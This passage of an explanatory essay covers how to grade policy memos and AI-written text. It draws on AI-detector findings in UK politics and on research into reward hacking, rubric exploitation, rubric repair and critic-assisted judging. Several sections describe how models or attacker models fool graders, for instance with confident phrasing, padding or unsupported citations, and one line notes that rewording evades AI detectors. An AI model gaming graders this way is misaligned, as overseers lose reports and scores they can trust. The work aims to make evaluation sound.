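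Pangram also flagged *The Productive State*, a manifesto of nearly 70 pages from a Labour group linked to Burnham, as mostly AI-written. In an Economist article that Mint republished, the group explained that one author had used Claude to compare and copy-edit sections that the two had drafted separately. Haigh said she had used AI for "version control". As the article points out, readers can detect AI in the final text but can't see how the authors used it.

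UnHerd's *Britain needs more than Manchesterism* (2026) described the same manifesto as one of the most serious economic frameworks from Labour's centre-left in many years, though it argued that the plan didn't go far enough. Neither this praise nor Pangram's result shows whether the manifesto is right. An expert would have to examine its main claims, such as the claim that public corporations could borrow at the government's interest rate.

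Detectors seem to be good at identifying AI text. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* reports that Pangram claims a false-alarm rate of one in 24,000, and estimates that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in Britain's parliamentary debates. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026), The Telegraph ran 260 recent government documents through Pangram and found that 7% were wholly or partly AI-written, including a defence paper at 85%. If Pangram's claim is accurate, false alarms are very unlikely to explain those 18 or so documents.

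Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes an analysis of about 4,200 proposals submitted to the British parliament. Researchers found growing use of AI but found no politician who disclosed it.

Rules about AI drafting also concern authorship and responsibility more than quality. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy but remain responsible for the result. The Institute for Government, a think tank, doesn't allow generative AI to draft the main text of its publications but does allow it to suggest a structure. One of its papers could therefore follow an AI's outline but contain no AI prose for a detector to find.

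The charge would still net only 2 million a year even if Pangram flagged Memo B and cleared Memo A. Authorship can still be a useful clue. The Economist article in Mint argues that writing helps people tighten their arguments, and that AI can cover up sloppy thinking. If AI-written memos in a particular office have often failed the six tests, an expert has reason to check the next one more closely. But a writer can avoid detection by rewording a memo without improving its analysis.

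### Designing a blind review

Suppose the council wants to know whether its analysts or a new AI system gives better advice. It chooses 20 decisions and gets a memo from each source on every one, making 40 memos. A review could then work like this:

1. A neutral editor makes a plain version of each memo, and the authors check it. Three reviewers see the plain version and three others see the original.
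2. The editor adds ten memos on other decisions, each with one planted error that affects the advice. One might confuse revenue with profit, and another might count faster buses and lighter traffic as separate benefits.
3. Reviewers who know the subject score each memo alone, first after 20 minutes and again after half a day with access to the sources. Each time, they also record which option they would choose.
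4. Reviewers recheck their own scores before discussing them. They keep a record of the originals and change a score only if someone gives them a reason.
5. At the end, reviewers guess who wrote each memo.

Each version needs at least three reviewers, because a single rater's scores in the intelligence report experiment were so unreliable. Even a short critique took Cooper and colleagues 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, mentions ratings that took over half an hour. If each review takes four hours, 50 memos with six reviewers each would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. A council that doesn't have that much time could use fewer decisions or only the plain versions, but should keep the planted errors.

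Planted errors show how reliably the reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose they catch 6 of the 10 planted errors and also find 12 real errors in the other 40 memos. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 40 memos contain about 12 / 0.6 = 20 errors, and the reviewers have missed 8. If the memos with planted errors score as well as the others, the scores probably depend little on substance. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors in the original versions than in the plain ones, the presentation is making mistakes harder to spot.

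If the AI system's memos lead in the 20-minute round of scoring but not in the half-day round, their presentation probably gave a misleading first impression. If the reviewers usually guess correctly which memos the AI system wrote, the blinding failed, and their opinions about AI may have influenced their scores.

With 20 decisions, the review can detect only a large difference. If reviewers prefer one source's memo on 15 of them, luck alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 4% of the time. A 12 to 8 split would give the council almost no evidence of a real difference.

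The writers shouldn't know in advance which errors the editor will plant, and each review should use new decisions. Otherwise the analysts, or the developers of the AI system, could prepare for those specific errors.

The council should also compare the options that reviewers chose after reading each memo. If reviewers choose the same option with either memo on 18 of the 20 decisions, switching to the AI system would rarely change what the council does, however much reviewers like its memos.

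## Can the grading be changed so that style stops paying?

On present evidence, changing the grading can only partly stop it from rewarding style. Some changes slow reward hacking or close loopholes before a writer finds them, though no one seems to have tried them on policy memos. The most obvious change, penalizing whatever graders overvalue, is one of the least reliable.

### Why a length penalty can backfire

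*Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for each token the Llama model wrote. It tested three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs for each.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

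The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but also made the model more confident and more often wrong on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that cutting hedges shortens an answer but also makes it sound more confident, which reward models tend to score highly. The researchers call it reward bias substitution when suppressing one bias leads training to exploit another.

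A page limit could do the same to Memo A. The quickest way to shorten it is to delete the caveats, which would make it sound brisker and more confident without fixing the gap in its argument.

Testing the new grading on old memos wouldn't show how analysts will respond to it. Suppose the council adds a length penalty, rescores last year's memos and finds that long ones no longer do better. Next year, one analyst might respond by cutting repetition and another by cutting doubts. Last year's memos are the same in either case, so no analysis of them can show which will happen. The researchers prove a general version of this. Depending on the model being trained, a fix can succeed, replace one bias with another or do outright harm while every result on the test texts stays the same, even if the true quality of each text is known.

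They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although in two of those the drop appeared only in the researchers' own retests. Twelve others found that quality improved after selection or training, but didn't check whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the new texts.

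In one retest, a published correction for length worked less well than its average result suggested. It cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of answers. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and for three of these models, length affected scores more than before the correction.

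The remedy is to have a model write new texts under the new grading, then measure their quality, length, confidence and flattery. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two different starting models. Even then, the test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a rubric never changes, a model that learns that a bulleted summary satisfies "well organised" is rewarded for the same trick at every later training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random selection of each rubric's criteria out of the score at every step, so that no trick raises the score every time. All the answers to a question are still compared on the same remaining criteria.

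GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in percent, for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

| | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
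| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, average late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Most of dropout's benefit came after the scores had peaked. With dropout, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Stopping at the peak would have beaten both, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much.

The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. In science, the model met 55.9% of the comparison criteria, up from 41.9%, which is encouraging for memos. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. When 60% were dropped, the medical model did slightly worse than with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what mattered.

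Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the researchers ran each version twice in only one setting, and in the other pair of runs there, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher, so differences this small could be luck.

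If the rubric never requires the council's memo to compare revenue with the cost of collection, dropout won't add that requirement, because it only selects from the criteria already there. Dropout would probably also have little effect on an analyst who has read the whole rubric, since covering every item is still the safest strategy when any of them might count.

### Attacking the rubric before training

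*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for repairing rubrics that have missing criteria. One language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion while doing the task badly. If the answer gets full marks and a separate AI judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that it preserves the sound criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

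The made-up rubric for the congestion charge includes the criterion "compares revenue with the cost of collection". An attacker could arguably meet it by writing that "revenue of 20 million compares favourably with the cost of collection", which gives the council no useful information. A repaired criterion might require the memo to state the net revenue and compare it with what parking prices would bring in.

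The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 during the process. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

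Three small models were then trained on the rubrics. Compared with models trained on rubrics from other methods, they ranked first on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or formatting. However, GPT-4.1 did the final marking, so these results also depend on an AI judge.

The weak point is the judge that confirms defects. If it misses that a memo has counted faster buses and lighter traffic as separate benefits, the rubric doesn't get repaired. If it confirms a defect that isn't there, the rubric gains a bad criterion. The method also takes many model calls per rubric, which is easier to justify for a rubric that an agency will use for years than for one written for a single memo.

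### How easily can a writer fool the rubric?

Agencies often check whether different judges agree when applying a rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) also measured how easily each rubric could be fooled. An attacking model read a criterion and wrote a response meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The fool rate is the share of these responses that both scored at least 7 out of 10 and were identified as exploits by a second model that couldn't see the score.

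The table compares rubrics from several sources. Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric are existing methods that derive criteria from people's choices between answers, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is what chance would produce.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
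| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, cautious repair | 0.52 | 36% |
| PReMISE, repair at any cost to agreement | 0.49 | 30% |

Inverse CAI's rubrics had the second-highest agreement of the six sources that Roy and colleagues audited but also the highest fool rate, so an agency that checked only agreement would have judged them favorably.

Each repair adds a short clause to a criterion. One caps the score if the response contains a false claim, however good the rest is. Another tells the judge to give no credit for headings that add no content. A third makes one requirement a precondition, so that strength elsewhere can't make up for failing it. However, an attacker can exploit a more specific criterion by imitating exactly what it requires. If claims must rest on evidence, for example, the attacker can add citations that don't support them.

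There are several reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Three people checked 42 of the responses and agreed with 16 of the 22 that the second model had called exploits. A better attacker might find more loopholes. Roy and colleagues also didn't train a model on the repaired rubrics, so we don't know how well the rubrics would resist long optimization.

The repairs that lowered the fool rate didn't help judges predict which answers people preferred, and a rubric may add little to those predictions. Kimi K2.5, acting as the judge, predicted people's choices 70.5% of the time both with the best rubrics and with no rubric. This is a reason to keep an overall comparison alongside any rubric, even a carefully repaired one.

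### A critic for a weaker judge

A judge usually sees only the memo's own argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a critic. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers after seeing only the first model's argument.

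The critic helped the judges in three of five pairings of models. Their scores rose by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Their rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims, and failed when either condition was missing. In one failed pairing, judges without a critic did their own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, they did so in 16% to 31%, because they mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are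 easy to test in advance.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a council could get most of the benefit from a single page of criticism.

These tasks all had answers that a computer could check, and Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended work to later research. They also didn't train a model on the judges' verdicts. I suspect a critic would help with some parts of a memo much more than others. A weak judge can verify in seconds an objection like "The memo never subtracts 18 million from 20 million," but not one like "Shopkeepers would lose more trade than the memo admits." If the judge believed the second objection without checking it, it might just be rewarding the critic's style instead of the author's.

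### Rewarding forecasts that later resolve

All of these fixes still rely on someone's opinion of a text. A forecast can instead be scored against events, so polished writing can't raise its score.

The form of the reward matters. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, a reward for being right treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so training on it can make a model less well calibrated even as its accuracy improves. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score described earlier. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, then

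reward = c − (q − c)²

A model whose answer has probability p of being right does best by stating p as its confidence, which gives it an average score of p². Likelier answers therefore always score higher on average, so the model has no incentive to give an answer it knows is wrong and admit as much. This holds even though a wrong answer loses only 0.01 points at 10% confidence, compared with 0.81 at 90%.

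Training a model with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities can improve its forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained versions of a model with several such rules. On 965 questions kept out of training, every version had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model.

Delay is one obstacle, since the reward for forecasting the revenue from a congestion charge may take years to arrive. Questions about past events can be graded immediately, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that the answers may already be in the model's training data. It also describes a model trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news stories, whose developers had not yet tested it in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

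A larger problem is how little of a memo resolves. Take the four-sentence opening suggested earlier, which recommended parking prices:

| Content | Can events score it? |
|---|---|
| Raise parking prices | No, because it is a recommendation |
| Parking prices will bring in 6 million, and a charge would bring in about 4 million | Only the first figure, if the council follows the advice |
| There is a 30% chance that the charge would raise more | No, unless the council introduces both |
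| The charge is better if the extra traffic it would remove is worth at least 2 million a year | No, because it depends on what the council values |

Forecast training would reward only one figure. It could still improve the probabilities in a memo, which readers find hardest to judge, but it would not stop the model from padding the rest.

### A revised rubric for the congestion memo

The proposed rubric below combines several of these ideas, but nobody has tested it. Each memo starts with 5 points and can't fall below 1. Length, headings and the number of considerations earn no points.

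| Requirement | If the memo fails |
|---|---|
| Gives the net revenue of both options, correctly worked out from its own figures | At most 2 points |
| Makes no false claim that affects the advice | At most 2 points |
| Switches its recommendation when the cost of collection crosses the break-even point | At most 2 points |
| States how much less traffic would have to be worth to reverse the advice | Minus 1 |
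| Gives a probability for its main forecast | Minus 0.5 |
| Counts no benefit twice | Minus 0.5 each time |
| Lists no consideration without its size or a reason why it can't change the advice | Minus 0.5 each time |
| Contains no empty hedges | Minus 0.5 each time |

Memo B gets 4, losing a point because it omits traffic. Memo A gets 1 because it fails the first and third requirements, doesn't give the size of the effects on air quality, shopkeepers or low-income drivers, has at least two empty hedges, and gives no probability or value for less traffic.

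The caps stop easy points from making up for the missing comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes other researchers' work on this problem, in which an answer earns credit for later steps despite skipping the step they depend on. If there were no cap, Memo A could earn credit for a careful plan to spend the revenue without showing that there is much to spend. The cap keeps its score from going above 2 while the comparison is missing, even if its author deletes every weak paragraph.

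The rubric allows either recommendation. Memo A's author can do the subtraction and still recommend the charge by arguing that less traffic is worth, say, 5 million a year. The charge is then worth 7 million in total, compared with 6 million from parking prices. This raises the break-even cost of collection from 14 million to 19 million, so the recommendation should change if collection costs 20 million. The council can see how much it would be paying for emptier streets and can disagree.

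Before anyone scores the memos, a critic should write up to a page on each, pointing to passages or sums that the judge can check. The judge should check them before giving a score.

In the last step, two or three people who know the subject but haven't seen the rubric read both memos in the same plain format and choose the one they would rather base the decision on. This is meant to catch the kind of reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges put the rubric aside. If the readers reject the memo with the higher score, the council should find out why before trusting either result. Averaging the two results would hide the disagreement. The council should also keep the comparison out of any training, or training will fit the model to those readers' preferences too.

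The rubric could encourage overconfidence, because the easiest way to avoid empty hedges is to express no doubt at all. The requirement for a probability only partly prevents this. The council could have a model write 100 drafts, keep the highest-scoring ones and check whether they are more confident than the rest without being more accurate.

### Faults it would still miss

Invented figures, such as a made-up 70%, would pass most of the rubric. If collecting the charge actually costs 12 million, the charge would net 8 million and beat parking prices on revenue alone. A memo that put the cost at 18 million could still have correct arithmetic and switch its advice at the right point. Only the second requirement covers this error, and only if someone traces the figure to its source.

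A memo could also cite accurate studies but only the ones that favour its advice. The critic might notice, but probably not if it knows no more than the author.

The rubric lists two options, so a memo gets no credit for proposing a third. A charge that applied only to lorries, or only at rush hour, might work better than either.

The first requirement works only because someone had already realised that the cost of collection might decide the matter. For an unfamiliar decision, the rubric's writer would have to do much of the analysis first. If they missed the decisive fact, a memo that included it would earn no rubric points for it, and would get credit for it only if the readers in the final comparison noticed.
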